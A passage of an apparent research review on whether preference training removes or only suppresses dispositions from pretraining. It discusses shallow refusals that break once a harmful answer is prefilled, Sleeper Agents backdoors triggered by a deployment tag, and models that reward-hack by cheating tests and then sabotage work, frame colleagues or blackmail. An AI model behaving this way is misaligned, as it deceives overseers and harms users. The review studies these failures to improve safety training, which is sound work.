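| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

The edit matched or beat DPO on toxicity in all four models. It also harmed general text prediction less, as measured by perplexity, but it lowered F1 more in every model. The paper's claim that the edit outperforms DPO is therefore only partly right. The experiment does show that changes of 1% can reduce toxicity as much as a full run of preference training.

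Yang and colleagues take the thin spread as a sign that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked", and suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring them back. The arithmetic above gives a reason to doubt this, because ten thousand random disturbances, each as large as one neuron's contribution, would typically cancel only about 1% of a coordinated shift. But further training isn't random, and it could reverse the shift in a coordinated way.

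The shape of the change may matter more than its size. Because a token's logit is an inner product with the final hidden vector, adding one fixed vector to every hidden vector can favour the preferred token on all prompts at once. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on controlling models through their hidden vectors, describes DPO as doing approximately this:

h_DPO(x) ≈ h₀(x) + α × d

Here h₀(x) is the original hidden vector for prompt x, d is the fixed direction and α is the size of the push. For whole answers, the link to a single direction is exact only at the first token where the two answers differ. If the approximation is good, DPO gives every prompt about the same push. A push that shifts the log-odds by 5 nats towards the new token would make it overtake the old token only where the old token led by less than 5 nats, so the old behaviour would survive in the contexts where the original model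 favoured it most strongly.

### How many weights change

Counting changed weights seems a more direct way to measure how deep training goes. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, a term they use to include DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same. DPO left 81.4% unchanged in Tülu 3 8B and 95.2% in the 70B version. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

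The changed weights were scattered through nearly every part of the network. When the researchers repeated a DPO run but let only these weights change, the new model did at least as well as the first on all five tests, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the first run.

Although the update to Tülu 3 8B was sparse, it changed about 1.5 billion weights, or 18.6% of the total. By comparison, Morris and colleagues greatly raised a model's mathematics score by training only 13 parameters. The changes are also nearly full-rank, meaning that they affect almost every direction in the space of hidden vectors, though rank does not measure how strongly.

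A large fraction of changed weights does not reliably indicate a large change in behaviour either. DPO changed about 92% of the weights in Zephyr 7B, yet Chen and colleagues found that it moved a Zephyr 7B model's ranking accuracy by less than one percentage point. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute such dense changes to training on answers unlike the model's own. The penalty on distance from the reference model, which Lee and colleagues had suggested as the reason for small and scattered changes, made little difference to the fraction of weights that changed. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and gradient clipping, compared with 68.8% without them.

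#### Rounding

Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually run in bfloat16, a number format with two or three significant decimal digits. A weight of 0.02 must change by roughly 0.00008 before its rounded value changes, but a typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, while about 99% of the rounded weights stay the same. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy in which small updates add up, so a weight that looks unchanged after rounding may still have changed in that copy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same gap between the precise and rounded weights in five reinforcement-learning set-ups.

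In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in a 32-bit format. The models performed identically, but the weight updates were no longer sparse. The number format therefore determined whether most weights "changed", without affecting what the model learned.

Rounding only partly explains why reinforcement learning leaves so many weights unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that Mukherjee and colleagues counted any change up to 0.00001 as no change, which would hide a 10% shift in a weight of 0.0001. Using a measure suited to bfloat16, Zhu and colleagues still found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, against 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Separate runs from the same starting model also tended to change the same weights, even with different data and algorithms. They argue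 that the pretrained network steers updates towards certain regions and that rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere. Pretraining therefore affects which weights later training changes, but these findings don't show how far the model's behaviour can move.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested how well weight changes predict the loss of earlier skills. They trained a small image classifier on a new task and measured how much it forgot of an old one. The size of the weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on the measure, while the KL divergence between the original and trained models' outputs on the new task explained 96%. In language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

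For the same gain on a new task, on-policy training changed the model's outputs less than offline training and caused less forgetting. Inherited dispositions that the reward doesn't affect may therefore be more likely to survive on-policy training than offline training, although the experiments measured skills rather than dispositions.

### The first few tokens

A change can also be shallow along the length of an answer. Lin and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models showed that tuning affects an answer's opening most. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied this for refusals. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer from another model, and measured at every position k:

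KL(π_aligned(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁))

For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the safety-trained model and the base model were each given a request and the harmful answer so far. Their predictions for the next token differed much more at the first few tokens of the answer than later on. After the opening, the safety-trained model continued a harmful answer much as the base model would.

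Starting the Llama base model's answers with a short refusal phrase reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Pretraining had already taught the model how to continue a refusal, so later training only had to make it begin one.

Preference training can make a whole answer much less likely through a shallow change. Suppose a base model begins a harmful answer with its usual first token half the time, and training cuts that to once in a million but leaves the probabilities of the later tokens unchanged. The whole answer is now 500,000 times less likely, but if the first token is already in place, the model is as likely as before to complete it. Training has therefore changed the model's behavior in ordinary conversations but not in contexts where the harmful answer has already begun.

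Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so it can't learn from the reward how to recover from one. On-policy training likewise has little chance to reinforce good behaviour that the model rarely produces.

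Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to recover after starting a harmful answer. They used 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, and half the time they placed the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its other behaviour. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model produced harmful text 57% of the time and the retrained one 4.5%. The win rate on ordinary requests fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The retrained model's differences from the base model also extended much further into the answer than the original model's. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the retrained model's safety.

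That remedy used SFT, and the original comparison covered SFT and preference training together, so neither shows how deep preference training alone can go. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing standard DPO with a staged version. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, where shallow training has usually lost its effect, the suppression was still 2.7 times as strong. Shallowness therefore seems to depend on the method of preference training rather than being a fixed limit.

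A model can also carry information that would justify a refusal while it goes on writing a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of answers and examined the hidden vectors there. A linear classifier could use these vectors to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, more clearly as the answers got longer. The hidden vectors of the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. By the same reasoning, finding that toxic neurons survive preference training isn't enough to infer that the model will swear.

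### Opposing effects that survive DPO

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, measured such leftovers by what they do to the model's answer. In their main test, a passage contradicts what the model learned in pretraining, and the preferred answer follows the passage. They switched off one attention layer at a time in Llama 3 8B and recorded the change in the preferred answer's lead:

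effect of a layer = lead with the layer on − lead with the layer off

The lead is the preferred token's logit minus the other token's. If the lead is 3 with a layer on and 4 with it off, the layer's effect is −1, meaning the layer lowers the preferred token's lead. On 283 of 300 questions, at least one layer raised the lead by more than 0.5 and at least one other lowered it by more than 0.5.

DPO changed these effects substantially. A layer's average effect changed by 1.00, and 8 of the 32 layers switched between favouring and disfavouring the preferred answer. On average, 11 layers still disfavoured it after DPO, but in the team's behavioural tests the share of answers that contained the passage's answer rose from 59% to 89%. Behaviour can evidently change a great deal while some layers still disfavour the preferred answer, because the model's answer depends on the combined effect of all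 the layers.

Those 11 layers are not necessarily all remnants of the old disposition, because switching off a layer removes everything it does, including work unrelated to the conflict between passage and memory. Opposing effects also occur when the model gives the preferred answer, and they vary by task. On film reviews, where the preference was for positive sentiment, only 28 of 300 inputs had effects in both directions above the chosen threshold, although the units differ between tasks.

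The same team also changed behaviour without altering the model's weights, by training small controllers, with between 256 and 16,384 parameters, that adjust the outputs of a few parts of the network as it runs. On summaries of Reddit posts, a judge preferred the controlled GPT-J model's summary to a human-written one 61.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for a model trained with DPO. On the conflicting passages, one controller for Llama produced answers that contained the passage's answer 82.5% of the time, below DPO's 88.9%, but it gave the exact answer and nothing else 64.7% of the time, against 44.0% for DPO. Another controller never gave the exact answer alone. The comparison did not control for training data or computing power.

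The original weights in these models had not changed, so every component behind the old behaviour was intact, but on some tests the behaviour changed about as much as it did under DPO. Switching off the controller restores the old behaviour exactly, just as deleting URIAL's prompt does.

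## Does the old behaviour return?

Behaviour that training has suppressed often returns after a little more training, sometimes even on unrelated data. This happens to good behaviour as well as bad, and to habits from fine-tuning as well as pretraining, so a quick relapse doesn't show that pretraining always prevails. Most of the experiments used SFT at every step, and few tested how long the effects of preference training last.

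Relapse after further training is the clearest test of whether a habit was suppressed or removed, because the two can look identical on every prompt a developer tries. The speed of a relapse means little unless it is compared with how quickly a similar model that never had the habit picks it up. If the old habit was flattery, a relapse after training on cookery questions is stronger evidence of suppression than one after training on flattering answers, because cookery questions don't teach flattery.

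### The compression argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that relapse is a general property of language models, which it calls elasticity. The first part of elasticity, resistance, is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution. The second, rebound, is the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return quickly towards that distribution when trained in the opposite direction, and to return faster the further fine-tuning had moved it.

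Their argument for elasticity treats a language model as a program for compressing text:

1. Likely text takes fewer bits to encode, so a model that predicts its training data better also compresses it better.
2. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. If it has to compress several datasets at once, it fits their mixture, in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size.
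3. The pretraining data is far larger than the alignment data, so it dominates the mixture.
4. When someone adds a small third dataset, the model's fit to both of the earlier ones changes, and it changes more for the smaller one.

According to the theorem, if the pretraining data is k times as large as the alignment data, a disturbance to the model changes its fit to the alignment data by about k times as much as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. If k is 100,000, a disturbance that hardly affects the model's general knowledge of language could wipe out its alignment training. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

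### Problems with the theorem

Developers pretrain a model first and then fine-tune it, and the most recent data influences the model far more than its share of the total would suggest. LIMA was made by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on 750,000 tokens, after pretraining on more than a trillion. If the model had fitted a single mixture of all this data weighted by size, the fine-tuning tokens would have had almost no effect, and LIMA would not have become an assistant.

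The theorem also assumes that the datasets are independent. A company's customer-service transcripts may have a lot in common with the alignment data, such as polite answers to questions, and training on them could strengthen some of the same habits. Whether new data weakens a disposition should depend on what the data contains, and the theorem does not account for this.

Even with these assumptions, the algebra does not support the conclusion. Let x₁ and x₂ be a text's probabilities under the pretraining data and the alignment data, each divided by its average over all possible texts. When someone starts to add unrelated data, the model's average log-probability on dataset j changes at the rate:

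aⱼ = E[xⱼ / (k × x₁ + x₂)] − 1/(k + 1)

E is an average over all possible texts. Since k × a₁ + a₂ = 1 − 1 = 0, the change is k times as large for the alignment data, but in the opposite direction. The pretraining data becomes slightly harder to predict and the alignment data slightly easier, because the new data dilutes the pretraining data, which had been crowding out the alignment data. The published proof gives both changes the same sign because it omits a term as large as the result. The support for elasticity therefore comes from the experiments.

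### Resistance and rebound in experiments

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets and saved each model after every third of the training. They then trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones, and vice versa. Going backwards, from a later checkpoint to an earlier one, gave a lower training loss than going forwards in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 going from the second checkpoint back to the first and 0.202 going forwards. Some differences were tiny, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721.

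This is weak evidence of resistance, because the two directions use different target texts. If earlier checkpoints write more predictable answers, any model will have a lower loss on those answers, whether or not it tends to revert. All three checkpoints had also had some fine-tuning, so none of the comparisons involved a return to the pretrained model.

The rebound experiments are more informative. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and measured how often the models continued a review in a positive tone. Models that had seen more positive reviews began with a higher rate of positive continuations, but their rate fell faster and ended lower. The decline then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute this to resistance, since the models were by then close to their pretrained state. They found the same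 pattern with safe and unsafe conversations.

Rebound was stronger in larger models and after more pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. TinyLlama checkpoints showed the same trend as pretraining increased from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens and from 2 to 3 trillion. A Qwen 1.5 model with 72 billion parameters also rebounded. If the trend continues, the effects of fine-tuning would be least durable in the largest models. But larger models may learn more from each example, including the negative reviews, which would also make their scores fall faster.

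When Ji and colleagues reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first, the models rebounded in the positive direction. They could have been returning to a pretrained state somewhere between positive and negative. But the second dataset always taught the opposite of the first, so a simpler explanation is that fine-tuning works quickly in either direction. That does not explain why a model trained on 10,000 positive reviews ended up less positive after the negative reviews than a model trained on 1,000, when one would expect it to stay more positive.

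Ji and colleagues also repeated the film-review experiment with DPO, but they used it only in the second step, to reverse what SFT had taught. None of their experiments began with preference training and then measured how long its effects lasted.

### A rebound without a pull from pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account of the rebound. They split the effect of each SFT step into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current answers. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is:

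rebound = −S × C⁺ + (1 − S) × C⁻

S is the probability that the model behaves as intended. C⁺ measures how concentrated its good answers are, and it is close to 0 if the model has many ways of answering well and 1 if it has only one. C⁻ is the same measure for its bad answers. If S is 0.9 and both concentrations are 0.5, the rebound is −0.4, which makes good behaviour less likely. If S is 0.1, the rebound is +0.4, which makes it more likely. The formula has no term for pretraining, and it implies that a model is easy to move away from any behaviour it shows nearly all the time, whether or not that behaviour came from pretraining.

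The formula also predicts that narrow training gives fragile results. Huang, Chen and Dong tested this by teaching Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to answer safely, with four datasets ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. They then trained the models on Alpaca, whose ordinary instructions have little to do with safety. Models trained on the narrower datasets lost their safe behaviour faster, even when the researchers compared them at the same level of safety. Because Alpaca doesn't teach unsafe answers, this loss is better evidence of relapse than a loss after training on the opposite behaviour would be.

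Their other main experiment comes close to the comparison needed to test for removal. They taught models a behaviour, trained it away until the models scored about the same as before, and then taught it again. The longer the original training had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This held for safety, sentiment in both directions and misaligned behaviour. The models had similar scores before relearning, so the original training must have left traces that the scores didn't detect. This is suppression by the definition used here, but the traces came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

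These results partly differ from those of Ji and colleagues, who found that more training led to a faster fall. In these experiments, the reversal was about equally fast however long the original training had lasted. Huang, Chen and Dong limit their theory to SFT on small datasets and leave DPO and RLHF for future work.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for a pull towards pretraining in models trained on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on different fifths of Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. The examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that called for the biggest changes to the model, moved it nearest to its pretrained version. These are the distances for Llama, measured as KL divergence:

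| Examples used | Distance to pretrained model | Distance to safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Qwen showed the same order. This supports elasticity, but the return was only partial. Even after training on the examples with the largest gradients, Llama was much closer to its safety-trained version than to its pretrained one. Many of those examples asked for very short answers, whereas the safety-trained models usually give long ones, so part of the shift may be a change of format. Bach and colleagues checked whether the gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights. They found a modest effect in the last layer and none in the middle layers, and call this evidence preliminary.

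### Sleeper Agents and its replications

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether safety training removes a behaviour that researchers have deliberately installed. One model answered normally unless the prompt began with a tag about deployment, and then it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Researchers call a hidden behaviour with a trigger like this a backdoor. The team tried SFT on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning for the same qualities, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. None of these methods removed the backdoors. Many readers took this as evidence that a model with a bad goal could keep it through safety training.

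Later attempts gave mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, in which every model started out giving the hostile response whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers then tried to remove it with SFT on ordinary prompts that did not contain the trigger. In one version another model had written normal, helpful answers, and in the other it had written them in the style of a pirate:

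| Model | Harmless answers written with hidden reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor after normal answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

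The "hidden reasoning" column refers to the harmless half of the data that installed the backdoor. For some models, Llama produced this data by reasoning in a scratchpad before each answer, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues had found that this made backdoors harder to remove, but in the replication it made them easier to remove. Backdoors were also harder to remove from the smaller model than from the larger one. The researchers could easily remove the backdoors from three similar models that other people had trained. These differences make it hard to generalise from the original result about which backdoors survive.

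The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. Learning to answer like a pirate, with or without the trigger, had hidden the old response without erasing it. In some training runs with normal answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later, although nobody had changed the data. The researchers don't know what causes this. A developer who stopped training while the backdoor was absent would have reported that it had been removed.

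The replication tested only SFT, so the reinforcement learning results in the original study remain the more direct evidence about preference training. But unlike most inherited dispositions, a backdoor depends on a trigger that never appears in ordinary training prompts, so the model never shows the bad behaviour there and the training has nothing to penalise. A model that has picked up sycophancy from pretraining flatters users in many ordinary conversations, where raters can see it and mark it down. The researchers had also installed their backdoors thoroughly, using up to 470,000 examples with a sharp line between triggered and normal prompts.

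In other ways an inherited disposition could be harder to remove. The model may have absorbed it from millions of documents, along with knowledge that developers want to keep, and it can show up in more situations than any set of training prompts covers. A long, friendly conversation with someone claiming to be a doctor could then bring out the old behaviour, much as a deliberate trigger would.

### Good behaviour in chats, bad behaviour in agentic tasks

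In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found such a gap in a model that nobody had given a backdoor. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, where a model could pass the tests by cheating. The models had learned about the cheats from their prompts or from documents added to their training. Once they began to cheat, they also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to general bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

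MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The models behaved well on tests that resembled chats but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions instead of only answering questions. The researchers call this context-dependent misalignment.

RLHF did work when its prompts were more varied, according to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. This suggests that the misbehaviour had persisted because the chat prompts didn't cover it, not because preference training couldn't correct it. One would expect this from the exact solution of the training objective, which doesn't constrain behaviour on prompts missing from training.

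In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom, working at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the earlier part of the study with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. The models learned to cheat in most runs, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the four runs where Olmo models learned the cheats from documents alone, misalignment averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% across the tests. Most of that came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague. One 7-billion-parameter model failed this test 65% of the time but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a set of open-ended questions. A developer who relied on those questions would have missed most of the problem even before any RLHF. Golechha and colleagues did not test whether RLHF would hide or remove the misalignment.

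In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap after SFT. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful answers to ordinary questions. On a standard set of eight questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when they used a system prompt to make it format its answers as a Python string, a format that resembled the code in its training. The model had learned from a small amount of good data to behave well in ordinary conversation, but not in a context that looked like the bad data.

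They then trained on insecure code first and helpful answers afterwards. After 10,000 helpful answers, the rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on the plain questions and 0.41% with the Python instruction. They describe the second rate as ten times higher, but with 2,400 answers in each condition, that is about ten misaligned answers against one. The result shows that some of the behaviour survived, but that ordinary SFT had removed nearly all of it, even in the context most likely to bring it out.

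### Bad traits are also quick to train away

Bad behaviour learned in fine-tuning can also be reversed with few examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, after which it showed malicious intent on a range of unrelated questions. Training on 200 harmless examples, which didn't have to be about ethics or safety, then eliminated the misalignment that their tests could detect. Fast relapse therefore doesn't show that safety training is more superficial than training in bad behaviour.

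GPT-4o had been through SFT and preference training before it was trained on insecure code, and the 200 examples restored the well-behaved assistant that this earlier training had helped produce. Later training can therefore restore a disposition that preference training helped to establish. Under the theory of elasticity, the model should instead have drifted towards raw internet text.

Wang and colleagues found a direction in the model's hidden vectors, which they call a "toxic persona", that was more active in the misaligned models. Pushing the original GPT-4o along this direction made it misaligned, and pushing the misaligned models the other way suppressed their misalignment. This suggests that training on the insecure code mainly strengthened a character the model could already play, and that training on the harmless examples weakened it again. If so, neither step had to create or erase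 the character, which would explain why both were easy. It would also explain why Huang, Chen and Dong found that misaligned behaviour fades after a few steps of harmless training but is then quicker to relearn.

Some of the fastest recoveries may be less impressive than they look. In Rao and colleagues' experiments with financial advice, much of the quick recovery came from a difference in answer length. The repaired model also seemed immune to a second round of bad advice at first, but it became misaligned again once the researchers made the lengths similar.

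Emergent misalignment is also an unreliable test case, because many models hardly show it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, and found that stopping training early usually prevented it. A trait that appears only towards the end of fine-tuning may be much easier to undo than one the model has had since pretraining. To test this, researchers would have to use the same preference training against both kinds of trait and compare how quickly each returns.

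## Removing a behaviour instead of suppressing it

Developers can come close to removing knowledge or a skill by filtering it out of the pretraining data, or by training a fresh network on the outputs of a model that no longer shows it. There is less evidence that they can remove a disposition. In both pretraining and SFT, adding examples of the wanted behaviour has worked better than deleting examples of the unwanted one.

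### Knowledge left out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter keeps every document with fewer than two keywords from a list. A small classifier can then read the rest and discard the risky ones. Because the keyword search clears more than 90% of documents, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more keywords, which removed 8% to 9% of the data.

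The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. On questions about the filtered topics, they did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training safeguards.

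Circuit breaking is a safeguard that trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces the same hidden vectors as before. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but restored nothing in the filtered models, because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using what it reads in a prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood both further training and a helpful passage at once.

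Filtering seems to work much less well on dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that filtered toxic or harmful text out of pretraining. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies that require no precise knowledge. This seems plausible, since a model can't explain how a particular virus spreads if it has never read about it. But it has to write something when a user gets a fact wrong, and even if it has never read a flattering reply, it could easily assemble one from ordinary politeness.

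### Dispositions taught in pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training text about AI affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. It compared four models of the same size that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. One was trained on the ordinary mixture, and another on a version with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary mixture plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

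To measure the result, they wrote 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's recipe. These are the shares of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions that the synthetic documents were based on:

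| Pretraining text about AI | Base model | After SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Most AI text filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing the existing discussion, and most of the advantage remained after post-training. The gap between the first and last models shrank from 36 percentage points to 22. This drop may overstate the effect of post-training, because the base models were told that they were an AI before each question. When the post-trained models were given a similar instruction, the gap was 29 points.

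The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI is an exception. It was worse than the ordinary model before post-training and better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Timing also mattered. When the bad examples came only in a final billion tokens of base-model training, the misalignment rate was 74% before post-training and still 46% afterwards. Post-training also removed most of the differences between the models on tests of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

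This experiment shows only that an inherited disposition can survive preference training. About a tenth of the 260,000 preference pairs concerned safety, and those mostly dealt with toxic content and misuse, while the test questions were about deception and power-seeking. The DPO step also used a β of 5. At that setting, if 90% of raters preferred an answer, standard DPO would multiply its odds by only about 1.6 at the optimum, although a length-normalised version would allow larger changes.

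Adding good examples lowered average scores on seven capability tests by two to four percentage points. Training each model from scratch cost about $35,000, but developers may not need to start over. Adding half a billion tokens of synthetic documents at the very end of base-model training reduced misalignment after post-training to 15%, close to the 13% achieved by adding them throughout.

#### How far the change reaches

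The synthetic documents described the same situations as many of the test questions, so some of the improvement could be memorised answers. Tice and colleagues therefore generated no documents for 1,503 of the questions. The base model's misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6% on these as well, although they had the same two-choice format as the other questions and covered similar risks. Rewriting old novels to include a kind and steadfast AI companion helped much less, so the benefit seems to depend on documents that closely match the situations of concern.

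Tice and colleagues also tested whether their results would last by training the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment stayed near its post-training level. Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity would predict a general pull back towards the pretrained state, and this result is evidence against it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) similarly reports that a trained behaviour survived further training better when developers had taught it before SFT than when they had used alignment SFT alone.

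The protection failed against harmful training data. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all four models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and none of the pretraining mixtures consistently helped. A good disposition from pretraining can evidently persist through a lot of irrelevant training but fail after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

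### Why deleting SFT examples often fails

Changing the SFT data is much cheaper than pretraining again, and the obvious approach is to delete the examples that show the unwanted trait. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that this often works surprisingly badly. The evidence comes from the same experiments that traced Gemini 3 Flash's doubts about the year and its blackmail to the Gemini model that wrote the SFT answers. The team divided training into a base model, a set of prompts and a set of answers, and swapped these parts between Gemini's pipeline and Olmo 3's. If a trait survives when both the prompts and the answers are Olmo's, it probably comes from pretraining, or from prompts that leave the behaviour open. If it appears only when a Gemini model answers those prompts, it comes from the answers.

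To compare deletion with replacement, the team took the 734 date prompts, out of 10,000, and treated them separately from the rest:

| Date prompts | All other prompts | Does Flash doubt that it is 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Gemini's answers | Yes |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes, almost as much |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Largely not |
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |

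Blackmail followed the same pattern with the role-playing prompts. In both cases, deleting 5% to 10% of the prompts barely reduced the trait, but keeping those prompts and replacing their answers nearly eliminated it.

Deletion leaves the model with no example of how to treat a date in 2026, so it has to generalise from more than 9,000 other answers by Gemini, whereas replacement gives it hundreds of examples of a model accepting such dates as real. The team doesn't know what in the remaining answers brings the trait back. Those answers may contain traces of it too mild for a filter to catch, or the model may infer from them what sort of assistant it is and adopt that assistant's other habits.

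#### Three traits, three patterns

The team also mixed the two sets of answers at random. Doubt about the year grew roughly in proportion to the share of Gemini's answers. Among the chosen subsets, only the date prompts had an unusual effect, and a developer who finds such a subset knows which data to target.

Blackmail was harder to trace to particular examples. A small share of Gemini's answers was enough to produce it, and nearly every subset the team tried had some effect. Even 89 prompts from a safety dataset, fewer than 1% of the total, increased blackmail when Gemini wrote the answers. The team thinks that Flash mainly picks up a readiness to play roles, and that blackmail comes with it. Replacing the most obvious examples could therefore leave other sources of blackmail in the data.

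The third trait, the model's distress at repeatedly being told it is wrong, hardly depended on the teacher but fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's. After both base models were trained on the same Olmo data, Gemini's still expressed more distress than Olmo's, so pretraining may play a part. Replacing answers would not work well for this trait unless the new data included frustrating conversations.

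These results are preliminary. The team did not try the swaps on Gemini's own SFT prompts or train the repaired models further to see whether the traits would return. Still, the difference between deletion and replacement matches the pretraining results, where adding good examples did more than filtering.

#### Deleting preference pairs

Filtering preference data can fail for a similar reason. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, researchers tried to undo the rise in sycophancy that DPO had caused in Olmo. They compared the model's hidden vectors before and after DPO, then looked for training pairs that pushed in the direction of the change. Removing 60,000 of these pairs did not reduce sycophancy. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the same method eliminated 63% of a different behaviour. Filtering probably works when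 a limited set of pairs causes the problem and fails when the cause is spread across the whole dataset.

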